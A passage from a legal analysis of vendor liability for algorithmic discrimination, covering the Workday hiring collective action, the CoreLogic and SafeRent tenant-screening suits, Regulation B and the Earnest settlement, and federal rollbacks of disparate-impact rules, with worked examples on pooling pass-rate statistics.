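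Critics have raised practical objections too. The Employer Handbook notes that no one has tested whether a rule from voting-rights cases carries over to employment. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can adequately explain, and that the legal question for any screening device is rightly "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

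Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Lin can find it persuasive or ignore it. The opinion also does not address the age statute, because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification like race. It therefore has the least effect on the age claim at the center of *Mobley*, although two appeals courts have refused to allow claims of that kind.

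### What the EEOC has withdrawn since June

The EEOC has continued to roll back its own rules. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also proposed to end the reports employers send it with data on their workforces (EEOC, 2026). Dubravka Tosic, who analyzes statistics for discrimination cases, told Bloomberg Government that she found this ironic because the same data can help an employer defend itself (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026).

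The EEOC next plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but the commission had not issued it as of early December. The rescission would not change how the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines apply them, and its effect on lawsuits should also be modest. By the EEOC's own account, its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so judges were always free to depart from the Guidelines. Plaintiffs could still offer the ratio of pass rates as evidence, and the significance test never depended on the Guidelines.

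Federal regulators have also moved against disparate-impact rules in housing and credit, while New York and New Jersey have strengthened theirs. Private applicants can still sue under the federal statutes, but they lose the EEOC's help. They must still file a charge with the agency before suing under Title VII, and if it closes the charge without investigating, they have to find the pass rates themselves. For someone rejected by a proprietary model, finding them may be the most expensive part of the case.

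## Joining applicants to hundreds of employers in one case

An applicant who sues alone has to pay for that evidence herself. Even if she obtains one employer's pass rates, the employer may have screened too few people to rule out chance. A vendor's customers together screen far more. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Workday, more than 11,500 organizations use its software. A suit against the vendor could therefore test one scoring model across many employers' applicants.

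Mobley and the other plaintiffs are trying to bring applicants to hundreds of employers into one case through a collective action and a class action. In a collective action, which federal law prescribes for age claims, each person must opt in. In a class action, the named plaintiffs represent everyone in a defined group, including people who have never heard of the suit.

### One policy for every applicant

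The age statute borrows its rules on collective actions from the Fair Labor Standards Act, a wage law, which lets people sue together if they are "similarly situated". In *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles* (2018), the Ninth Circuit approved a two-stage procedure for deciding who qualifies. At the first stage, the judge asks little more than whether the complaint makes the similarity plausible. If it does, the only consequence is that potential members receive notice of the suit. At the second stage, after the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to decertify the collective, and the judge then examines the evidence much more strictly.

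On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Mobley only the first stage. Workday had asked her to require more proof because the parties had already exchanged some evidence. She refused, reasoning that she would have to guess how much was still missing and that a defendant could gain by holding back documents until after the ruling. Workday also cited decisions in which the Fifth and Sixth Circuits warned that sending notice to ineligible people amounts to soliciting lawsuits. Those circuits require more proof before notice goes out, so the same motion might have failed in Texas or Ohio.

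Mobley had to identify something that applicants to different employers had in common. Judge Lin accepted Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". Workday objected that each customer chooses whether to turn the AI features on. Lin answered that her definition of a denied recommendation excludes people who applied only to employers that left those features off.

Workday also argued that a feature could affect older applicants at one employer and not at another. Lin relied on *Ellis v. Costco* (2012), a case about women's promotions in which the same district court accepted nationwide statistics even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination. The comparison is imperfect because Costco was one company that set its promotion practices centrally, whereas Workday's customers have little in common except their vendor. Lin's order therefore depends on the software working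 in much the same way for every customer, and she left Workday free to prove later that it does not.

Workday wanted to limit the collective to people like Mobley, who had applied for many jobs, met the minimum requirements for all of them and never succeeded. Lin saw no need for this limit, because a disparate-impact claim does not require proof that each applicant was qualified. She also considered standing, the rule that a federal court can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered an injury. She held that the injury here is losing the chance to compete on an equal footing, not losing the job. A 55-year-old who would have lost to a better candidate anyway can therefore seek an order to stop the practice, as long as she intends to apply through Workday again. That applicant might recover no money, since qualifications can affect standing to claim damages. Lin suggested that a trial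 could decide liability for the whole group first and damages person by person afterwards.

### What the figure of 1.1 billion counts

Workday tried to stop the notice partly by pointing to how many people might respond. It told Lin that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period at issue, and that notice could invite "hundreds of millions" of potential plaintiffs. PPC Land then described the collective as potentially representing hundreds of millions of applicants over forty.

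The 1.1 billion figure counts applications, not people, and Mobley alone sent more than 100. It includes applications from people under forty, applications to employers that never turned on an AI feature, and rejections that a recruiter decided on and entered by hand. It therefore doesn't measure how many people Workday's AI rejected. Lin called it a "rough estimate" that ignored the limits in her definition. She added that even an enormous collective would be no reason to withhold notice, since it would be that large because Mobley had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating against a great many people.

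### From notice to 15,000 opt-ins

Lin expanded the collective to include people scored by HiredScore's features, Spotlight and Fetch. In her *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* of 29 July 2025, she held that the features were part of Workday's "job application platform", the phrase used in the collective's definition, PPC Land reported. Workday had until 20 August to propose a timetable for identifying the customers that had enabled the features, according to a correction by HR Dive.

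Lin left the differences between the scoring methods for the decertification stage, and they may matter a good deal. Candidate Skills Match mainly compares skills, whereas Spotlight also considers location, education and minimum years of experience. Years of experience are closely related to age, so proof that Spotlight affects older applicants would be weak evidence that Candidate Skills Match does too.

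The plaintiffs then proposed that applicants pick the employers they had applied to from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday objected that publishing the list would be "unfairly prejudicial" to those customers and could hurt its own competitive position, HR Dive reported. Lin settled on a compromise in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025):

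1. Applicants enter the name of each employer to which they have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020.
2. An independent administrator compares the names with Workday's list of employers that used its AI features. Anyone with a match may opt in.
3. The parties obtain evidence from those employers about whether the AI recommended each person. By the final certification stage, the plaintiffs must show that it did not.

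Lin proposed in her *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that Workday pay for the extra work of matching names, because only Workday had asked for manual entry. Her final order kept that term. The arrangement protects customers' identities, but an applicant who has sent hundreds of applications may forget the one employer that would have qualified her.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the notice plan on 2 December 2025. According to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks, the plaintiffs had to advertise at their own expense on social media rather than on Workday's platform, and people could join until 7 March 2026. More than 15,000 people joined. They had passed a check on where they applied, but nobody had yet established that an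 AI feature had scored them.

### Who has to hand over the data

The third step depends on records that Workday hosts for its customers. In May 2025, Lin expected Workday to be able to get these records because its contracts let it access applicants' data under a court order. But on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Maatman and colleagues explain that a party has to produce only what it controls, and that the contract term did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Meanwhile, some customers that had received subpoenas were telling the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

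Her ruling removes much of the practical advantage of suing the vendor. The plaintiffs have one defendant, but they may still have to collect the evidence from hundreds of employers that are not in the case and have little reason to help.

In the same order, Beeler found Workday's bias-testing data privileged because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but she held that referring to its existence did not waive the privilege. She did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it had filed with the EEOC, and its records for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools on its own applicants, so these documents may show what it knew about disparities. They are a poor substitute for customers' data, because the EEOC reports count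 employees by race, sex and type of job but not by age, and a disparate-impact plaintiff does not have to prove knowledge.

### When pooling helps and when it misleads

Suppose 100 employers use the same scoring model, and each screens 50 older and 50 younger applicants. At every employer, 20 of the older applicants (40 percent) and 25 of the younger ones (50 percent) pass. The older applicants' pass rate is exactly four-fifths of the younger applicants' rate, so the four-fifths test would not flag any of the employers.

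At a single employer with 50 applicants in each group and an overall pass rate of 45 percent, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or about 10 percentage points. The 10-point gap is therefore about 1 standard error, which could easily arise by chance, so applicants could not rule out chance using only their own employer's figures. Pooling all 100 employers gives 5,000 applicants in each group. The gap stays at 10 points, but the standard error falls to about 1 point, so the gap is about 10 standard errors and chance is no longer a credible explanation.

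Real results would vary more from employer to employer. If the model's true effect were a 10-point gap everywhere, chance alone would make older applicants do at least as well as younger ones at roughly one employer in six. That supports Lin's use of *Costco*, since we should expect a few employers to show no visible disparity even if the model disadvantages older people at all of them.

Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists at no employer. Suppose one employer passes 10 percent of its applicants and another passes 60 percent, each treating older and younger people alike. Most of the older applicants happen to apply to the stricter employer:

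| | Older applicants who passed | Younger applicants who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter employer | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| More generous employer | 120 of 200 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Both | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The pooled gap of 30 points is about 14 standard errors. By that measure, the evidence is stronger than in the first example. Yet neither employer passed older applicants at a lower rate than younger ones.

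An analyst can avoid this error and still combine employers:

1. For each employer, calculate how many older applicants would have passed at that employer's overall pass rate.
2. Subtract that number from the number who did pass.
3. Add up the differences, and compare the total with what chance would typically produce.

In the first example, 22.5 older applicants should have passed at each employer, but 20 did. The total shortfall is 250, and chance variation is typically about 25, so the shortfall is still 10 standard errors from zero. In the second example, the shortfall is zero at both employers.

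Differences among Workday's customers are a reason to compare applicants within each employer, and preferably within each job, before combining the results, but they do not by themselves make a joint case impossible. The analyst needs to know the employer, job, outcome and age of every applicant, including the younger ones, who have no stake in the age claim. Even with this method, the combined result can hide harm if a model disadvantages older people at some employers and favors them at others.

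### The motions now before Judge Lin

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over forty and people with disabilities. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), an account of a Reuters report by the Dayton radio station BIN 1340, describes how the plaintiffs mainly say the harm occurs. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces to identify desirable applicants, so the AI can reproduce biases in those employers' past hiring. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs again point to how quickly some rejections arrived. To show the scale, they cite a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million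 offers.

Applicants on the platform receive about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applications are rejected whether or not a model took part. The argument about training is more useful to the plaintiffs because it gives all the class members the same mechanism to prove. Its weakness is that a model trained on each employer's workforce might behave differently at each employer.

The applicants' best legal support is a Supreme Court remark, quoted by Judge Lin in 2025, that a biased test can justify a class action on behalf of every applicant it might have harmed. Workday's description of its product as "off the shelf" also helps them somewhat, because a uniform product is easier to judge in a single case.

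Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the class and moving to decertify the age collective. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday described the proposed classes as "millions of applicants" to thousands of openings at hundreds of employers over six years. Workday also said the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. For the overwhelming majority of the people who opted in, Workday says "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them, and it says none has shown an injury traceable to the company.

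The opt-in plan partly explains why the plaintiffs' declarations cover only 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. A person qualified by applying to one employer on Workday's list, so she could have sent most of her applications to employers not on it. But with so many employers in the second group, qualifying established little about whether an AI feature had scored any given application. If none scored a person's application, she competed on the same footing as everyone else, and Lin's account of the injury excludes her.

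The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Those who opted in can state their own ages, but a pass rate for older applicants means little without one for younger applicants. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years to estimate age for sending notice, as the same district court had done in *Heath v. Google*. An expert could try the same approach if employers supply the résumés. The lack of an opinion on causation is less damaging at this stage, because the question is whether common evidence could settle the issue, not whether it already has. Lin will still want to know what that evidence would be, because plausible allegations, which were enough in May 2025, no longer are.

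The class motion must also overcome *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women because Walmart had left pay and promotion to the discretion of local managers. Workday says its customers make their own decisions, and if they do, their recruiters resemble those managers. But if one model scored every applicant before a recruiter saw the applications, the case is closer to a challenge to a single biased test.

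Which comparison fits depends partly on what makes a vendor an agent. In 2025 Lin treated the system's effect as a common question "regardless of the degree to which particular employers place weight on those recommendations". That approach works if taking part in the decision is enough to make a vendor an agent, because Workday's software takes part in the same way for every customer that uses a given feature. Under Chang's test of decisional weight, the plaintiffs would need evidence of how recruiters behaved at each employer, and a class would be much harder to justify.

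The plaintiffs' lawyers are another obstacle, because a judge may certify a class only if its lawyers can represent it adequately. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's record of the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that they denied unreasonable delay and said the AARP Foundation and other lawyers were in "serious discussions" about joining them.

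Lin could also narrow the case, for example by certifying a separate class for each feature, limited to people whom that feature scored. If she decertifies the age collective, the people who opted in will have to pursue their claims individually. Each person would then depend on figures from the few employers that rejected them, where even a real disparity may be only one standard error.

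## Tenant screening

Mobley has to show that Workday was the employers' agent because the employment statutes ban discrimination only by employers and a few other named bodies. Rejected tenants can sue a screening company without showing that it was the landlord's agent. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids refusing to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, national origin or certain other characteristics. Because this ban applies to anyone who commits the act, a screening company can be directly liable even if it is nobody's agent, provided it made the home unavailable itself.

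Two lawsuits have tested that condition, both against SafeRent Solutions, which was called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions when the first suit began. On 20 July 2023 a federal judge in Connecticut ruled for the company on the housing claims after a trial. Six days later a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss similar claims about a different product, and the company settled.

### Direct and vicarious liability in housing

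In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), an interracial couple alleged that a real-estate salesman had kept them from buying a house because of race, and they sued him, his company and its owner. The Supreme Court held that the ordinary rules of vicarious liability apply under the Fair Housing Act. A company is liable for what its salesman does in the course of his work, even if the company itself is blameless, but the owner is not liable merely because he could have controlled the salesman.

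Under *Meyer*, a landlord is liable for discrimination by a screening company that acts as its agent. The decision does not make the screening company liable for the landlord's choices, so tenants who want to sue the company rely on direct liability.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the federal housing regulator, put both direct and vicarious liability into a 2016 regulation, 24 C.F.R. § 100.7. A person is directly liable for their own conduct if it results in discrimination, and for failing to stop discrimination by someone else if they knew or should have known of it and had the power to correct it. They are vicariously liable for discrimination by their agents and employees, whether or not they knew of it. § 100.7 is not among the fair-housing rules that HUD proposed in January to repeal or revise (HUD, 2026).

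### How CrimSAFE worked

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that she could care for her son Mikhail, whom an accident had left unable to walk or talk. WinnResidential, which managed the building, rejected him after running his name through CoreLogic's criminal-records product, CrimSAFE. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023) describes how the product worked:

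1. CoreLogic collected criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions and sorted them into 36 categories of offense, largely following the FBI's.
2. The landlord filled in a grid. For each category, it entered how many years back a conviction or a mere charge should count, with separate entries for felonies and lesser offenses. The limit was 99 years for convictions and seven for charges.
3. The landlord's staff typed in an applicant's name, birth date and address. CrimSAFE searched for matching records and dropped those that the grid excluded.
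4. If any records remained, the default report said "Record(s) Found" and told staff to check that they belonged to the applicant and then follow the landlord's own policies.

For the same applicants over the same period, CoreLogic's unfiltered product reported a criminal record for 14 percent, while the filtered product, CrimSAFE, reported one for 6 percent.

By default, every user could open the full record. WinnResidential turned that off for its on-site staff because it feared their leasing commissions would influence their decisions. The property manager in Windham therefore saw only that Mikhail had a record, and she told his mother that the application had failed. Executives could have looked up the details, a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania later withdrew the charge, and WinnResidential let him move in almost 14 months after rejecting him. It also paid $50,000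 to settle a complaint to Connecticut's human-rights commission.

### Three rulings on CoreLogic

Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic in 2018, arguing that screening by criminal record disproportionately excludes Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2019 the federal district court in Connecticut refused to dismiss the case. It reasoned that CoreLogic had presented itself as an expert in choosing tenants and that, on the facts alleged, its product determined who qualified for an apartment. The court also feared that landlords could otherwise evade the Fair Housing Act by having an intermediary discriminate for them.

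The evidence at trial changed the result. Judge Vanessa Bryant heard ten days of testimony and found that the landlord decided who would see the records, which records counted, how staff would review them, and whether to accept the applicant. CoreLogic only supplied information, so its link to the rejection was too "tenuous" for liability.

There was some evidence against this finding. In a sales document from August 2015, eight months before Mikhail's rejection, CoreLogic had promised that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". The settings page was titled "Manage criminal acceptance decisions". CoreLogic's managers told landlords what settings other customers used, and a 2019 summary for WinnResidential suggested increasing its settings if it had trouble with crime. Bryant gave this evidence little weight because landlords could change the settings at any time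 and CoreLogic told them that the choice was theirs. She also dismissed the "decline" wording as mostly older material that newer documents contradicted. The finding is reasonable, but another judge might have given more weight to what CoreLogic promised its customers.

In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), decided on 20 February, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed Bryant's ruling on Arroyo's race and national-origin claim but corrected Bryant's reasoning. Bryant had first asked whether the Act applied to CoreLogic. Judge Steven Menashi wrote for the court that the Act "does not exclude any class of defendants". Arroyo lost because she had not proved that CoreLogic proximately caused the rejection.

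The Second Circuit took a strict view of proximate cause, based on the Supreme Court's *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017). The harm must follow at the first step after the defendant's conduct, and foreseeability is not enough. After CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, WinnResidential still had to choose the settings, interpret the report and decide on the application. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented discrimination by withholding old records and charges that never led to a conviction. Judge Menashi answered that federal law allowed CoreLogic to report this information and that restricting it would only have made the landlord less likely to make a discriminatory decision.

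The court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue, because an advocacy group cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a practice. It reversed a small award against CoreLogic under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The standing ruling may matter more to future tenants, since few people denied an apartment can pay for a ten-day trial on their own.

### The SafeRent Score

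Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a public housing voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent. In 2021 Metropolitan Management Group rejected her application for an apartment because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She alleges that the apartment she found instead cost $200 more a month and was in an area with more crime.

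The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) sets out what Louis and a second tenant, Monica Douglas, alleged about the score. SafeRent's algorithm rates each applicant from 200 to 800, using credit history, bankruptcies, overdue debts, payment performance and evictions. It doesn't account for vouchers, even though the housing authority pays the voucher's share of the rent directly to the landlord. The landlord chooses a minimum score, and SafeRent then reports "accept", "decline" or "accept with conditions". SafeRent doesn't tell landlords how it weights the factors and doesn't let them change the algorithm.

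The plaintiffs had no figures on how many Black, Hispanic or white applicants the score had rejected. They relied on credit scores in the general population:

| October 2021 | Median credit score | Share with a subprime score |
|---|---|---|
| White consumers | 725 | 18.3% |
| Hispanic consumers | 661 | 31.5% |
| Black consumers | 612 | 45.1% |

Judge Angel Kelley accepted the inference that a score based largely on credit history would lead to more rejections of Black and Hispanic applicants. That was enough for a complaint, because SafeRent kept the score's weights secret and the plaintiffs could not have supplied them, but it would have been weak evidence at trial. The race claim concerned only voucher holders, all of whom have low incomes, and the racial gap in credit scores may be smaller among them than in the whole population. The claim on behalf of voucher holders of every race was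 more direct, because the score left out the voucher payments, which made their rent more likely to be paid.

SafeRent argued that landlords, not SafeRent, made housing decisions. Judge Kelley replied that the Fair Housing Act does not require the defendant to make the final decision, and that SafeRent allegedly did control it, because it alone determined how to calculate the score. She also let claims under Massachusetts housing law proceed. That law lists the kinds of business it covers, but it also forbids anyone to aid or abet a violation, so a vendor that helps select tenants can be liable too.

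The parties agreed to settle in March 2024, and Kelley gave final approval on 20 November. Fortune (2024) called the settlement one of the first of its kind. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), it would pay up to $2.275 million: $1.175 million for the tenants and administrative costs, and up to $1.1 million for the tenants' lawyers. Both classes consisted of voucher holders, so Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers had no share in the money.

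The settlement bars SafeRent for five years from putting a score, or an accept-or-decline recommendation based on one, in reports on certain applicants, including those who use vouchers. According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), a landlord that requests a SafeRent Score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. The settlement therefore addresses the score's most obvious flaw by no longer scoring the people it misjudged, but it doesn't resolve whether the score discriminates by race.

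### Why the outcomes differed

The facts about SafeRent in this table are allegations that no court has tested.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's part | Finds records and sorts them by offense | Chooses the factors and weights and calculates the score |
| Landlord's settings | Which offenses count, and for how long | The minimum score |
| Message to the landlord | "Record(s) Found", with an instruction to check them | Accept, decline or accept with conditions |
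| What the landlord can see | The full record, unless it restricts access | The score, but not the formula |
| Stage of the ruling | After trial | Motion to dismiss |

The procedural stage explains much of the difference between the SafeRent and CoreLogic rulings. Kelley distinguished the CoreLogic trial decision partly because the judge there had heard the evidence. In 2019, when CoreLogic's case was at the same stage as SafeRent's, the court also ruled for the tenants. If SafeRent had gone to trial, it could have shown that some landlords overrule the score. Douglas, for example, got her apartment after appealing to a different landlord.

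The most important of the other differences is who set the criteria. Suppose a landlord requires a score of 500 and an applicant has 520. If SafeRent then gives more weight to old debts, the applicant's score may drop to 480, below the cutoff, although the landlord has changed nothing and may not know why. CoreLogic had less control over the criteria. It could reclassify an offense, but the landlord decided whether a five-year-old theft conviction mattered.

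The landlord's access to the underlying information is a better ground for distinguishing the products than the wording of the report, because it is harder to fake. A vendor can easily replace "decline" with "records found," and a leasing agent who cannot see the records may treat both as a rejection, as the one in Windham did. WinnResidential's executives could read about the shoplifting charge and decide that it was trivial, whereas Metropolitan could see that Louis had a low score but not how much of it came from debts unrelated to rent.

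Despite these differences, the tenants might still have lost under the Second Circuit's first-step rule. Metropolitan, like WinnResidential, chose a setting and sent the rejection. But the Second Circuit also stressed that the screening policies "did not originate with CoreLogic". SafeRent created its own formula, and a landlord that says it cannot override the result has hardly made a separate decision. Massachusetts is in the First Circuit, so the Second Circuit's ruling would not have bound Kelley.

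### Would the same facts decide a hiring case?

Some of these facts would also matter in a hiring case, but not always for the same side. In *CoreLogic*, the landlord's control over the product helped the vendor because it suggested that the landlord had caused the rejection. In an agency claim, the applicant has to prove the customer's control, so evidence of it helps the applicant. Workday's configuration argument is therefore a stronger defense against a causation claim than against an agency claim.

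The trial decision still gives Workday some support on agency. CoreLogic's contract provided that neither company was the other's agent, and Bryant agreed that there was no agency relationship. But she addressed the point mainly in a footnote about whether CoreLogic might be liable for its customers' conduct, and she did not need to consider Mobley's delegation theory.

An employer's own knockout rule resembles the CrimSAFE grid and Judge Lin's spreadsheet because the customer sets the criteria. Candidate Skills Match is closer to the SafeRent Score because the vendor's model does the rating, although its output does not include an instruction to decline anyone.

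Seeing the underlying information is less helpful in hiring. The shoplifting charge was the only reason for Mikhail's "Record(s) Found" result, so an executive who read the charge could judge it. A recruiter who reads a résumé still doesn't know why the model rated it poorly. CrimSAFE also directed staff to look more closely at the people it flagged, whereas a ranked list draws attention away from people with low scores.

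The two courts have also defined the harm differently. Arroyo argued that it was enough for CrimSAFE to make housing harder to obtain, but the Second Circuit disagreed. It treated the rejection as the harm, and the rejection came after the landlord's decisions. For Lin, the harm to an older applicant is losing the chance to compete on an equal footing. A biased score could cause that harm as soon as an employer uses it to sort applicants, before any recruiter makes a final choice. If Lin keeps that view, a first-step rule would hurt Mobley's case much less than it hurt Arroyo's.

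The Second Circuit's treatment of *Staub*, the case of the dismissed army reservist, is less helpful to Mobley. Arroyo relied on *Staub* to argue that the landlord's final say did not break the causal chain from CoreLogic to the rejection. Menashi read the case as covering a decision-maker who exercises no independent judgment and acts as a "mere conduit." That is narrower than *Staub* itself, which held that a biased report could remain a cause even after an independent investigation. On Menashi's reading, Mobley would need evidence that recruiters simply followed the scores. He would have a better argument than Arroyo that the policy came from the vendor, because a vendor's model supplies its own standard.

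### HUD's withdrawal from disparate impact

The federal government once supported the tenants' position. In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the Massachusetts court that screening companies' activities "fall squarely within the statute's reach". In 2024 HUD issued guidance on tenant screening that applied the Act to screening companies as well as landlords. HUD has since revoked guidance documents that it considers inconsistent with the Act's text and now gives priority to cases of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Tenants therefore have little reason to expect HUD to act on the 2024 guidance, whatever its formal status.

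HUD's disparate-impact regulation, § 100.500, dates from 2013 and uses three steps much like those in Title VII. In January 2026, following Executive Order 14281, HUD (2026) proposed to remove the regulation. NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing, notes that the proposal would not replace it and would leave the standard to the courts. In August HUD proposed similar cuts to its rules for organizations that receive its funding and reopened public comment for 60 days. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

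Repeal would not end private lawsuits, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. But it would remove the regulation from which the Second Circuit took its three steps, including the landlord's or vendor's duty to justify a harmful practice. Judges would then have to find support for those steps in earlier cases. Repeal would not affect the proximate-cause rule that defeated Arroyo, because that rule comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Act.

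## Credit decisions and consumer reports

Lenders also buy scores from outside companies, and two federal statutes can make such a company liable even if it is not an agent. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination by a "creditor", so a vendor that is itself a creditor is directly liable for discrimination. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people for others to use in decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company, under the FCRA.

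### When a vendor is a creditor

ECOA defines a creditor as anyone who regularly "extends, renews, or continues credit" or regularly arranges for someone else to do so. The definition also covers an assignee, a company that takes over a loan from the original creditor, if the assignee "participates in the decision" to lend. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which defines a creditor more broadly as a person who, in the ordinary course of business, "regularly participates in a credit decision, including setting the terms of the credit".

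That wording is close to Judge Lin's reason for treating Workday as an agent, that its software allegedly took part in the decision. But Regulation B does not require the lender to control the vendor or delegate anything to it. The official commentary gives the example of a potential loan buyer that influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet* (2004), the Seventh Circuit treated a car dealer as a creditor when the dealer had decided not to send a customer's application to any lender. Software that filters out applications before a lender sees them has much the same effect.

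A company that sells a general-purpose credit score probably falls outside the definition, because the lender chooses the cut-off and weighs the score against income and other facts. A vendor whose model approves the applicant and sets the interest rate, with no review by the lender, has a much weaker argument that it does not participate. A vendor that builds a custom model for the lender to run falls in between, because the vendor chose how to weigh the applicant's data but the lender may set the cut-off and the price.

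A vendor could also argue that Regulation B goes further than the statute, which mentions participation only for assignees. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to defer to the CFPB on that point. The CFPB's best answer is that Congress authorized it to write rules that carry out the Act's purposes and prevent evasion. The Seventh Circuit relied on that authority in *CFPB v. Townstone Financial* (2024), when it upheld Regulation B's protection of people who have not yet applied for credit.

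Under Regulation B, a vendor that is a creditor is responsible for the lender's violation only if the vendor knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved in the transaction. This would usually protect the vendor from liability for a loan officer's biased overrides, but not for its own formula.

### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office held Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, responsible for the models it used. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay the state $2.5 million, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The company used algorithmic models to decide who qualified for a loan and on what terms. It had done so since 2014, in a three-stage process, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

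One of the model's variables was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a school's borrowers default on their loans. Two graduates with the same income and credit history could receive different offers because of how other people from their schools had repaid. The attorney general alleged that, for one product, the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized. The announcement gives no approval rates, so it does not show how large the disparity was.

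The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and had never tested them for disparate impact. A separate knockout rule automatically denied some applicants because of their immigration status. That rule required no machine learning, and in a hiring case it would resemble criteria that an employer sets itself.

Earnest agreed to stop using the school variable and the immigration rule. It must also maintain written policies on its use of AI, set up a detailed governance structure and report regularly to the attorney general. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that the agreement was an assurance of discontinuance, which the state used in place of a court order. No court therefore decided whether Earnest had broken the law.

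The attorney general described the models as Earnest's own, so the settlement did not test whether an outside developer would be a creditor. Buying the models from a vendor would not have helped Earnest, because a lender is a creditor whoever wrote its software. A lender that buys a proprietary model may not know that the model contains a school variable.

### Regulation B after July 2026

The allegations against Earnest rested on both ECOA and the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, according to the National Law Review. The CFPB has since tried to eliminate disparate-impact liability under ECOA. It proposed the change in November 2025 and published its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July, Regulation B has expressly stated that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The CFPB had already stopped using the theory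 in lender examinations and enforcement cases, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

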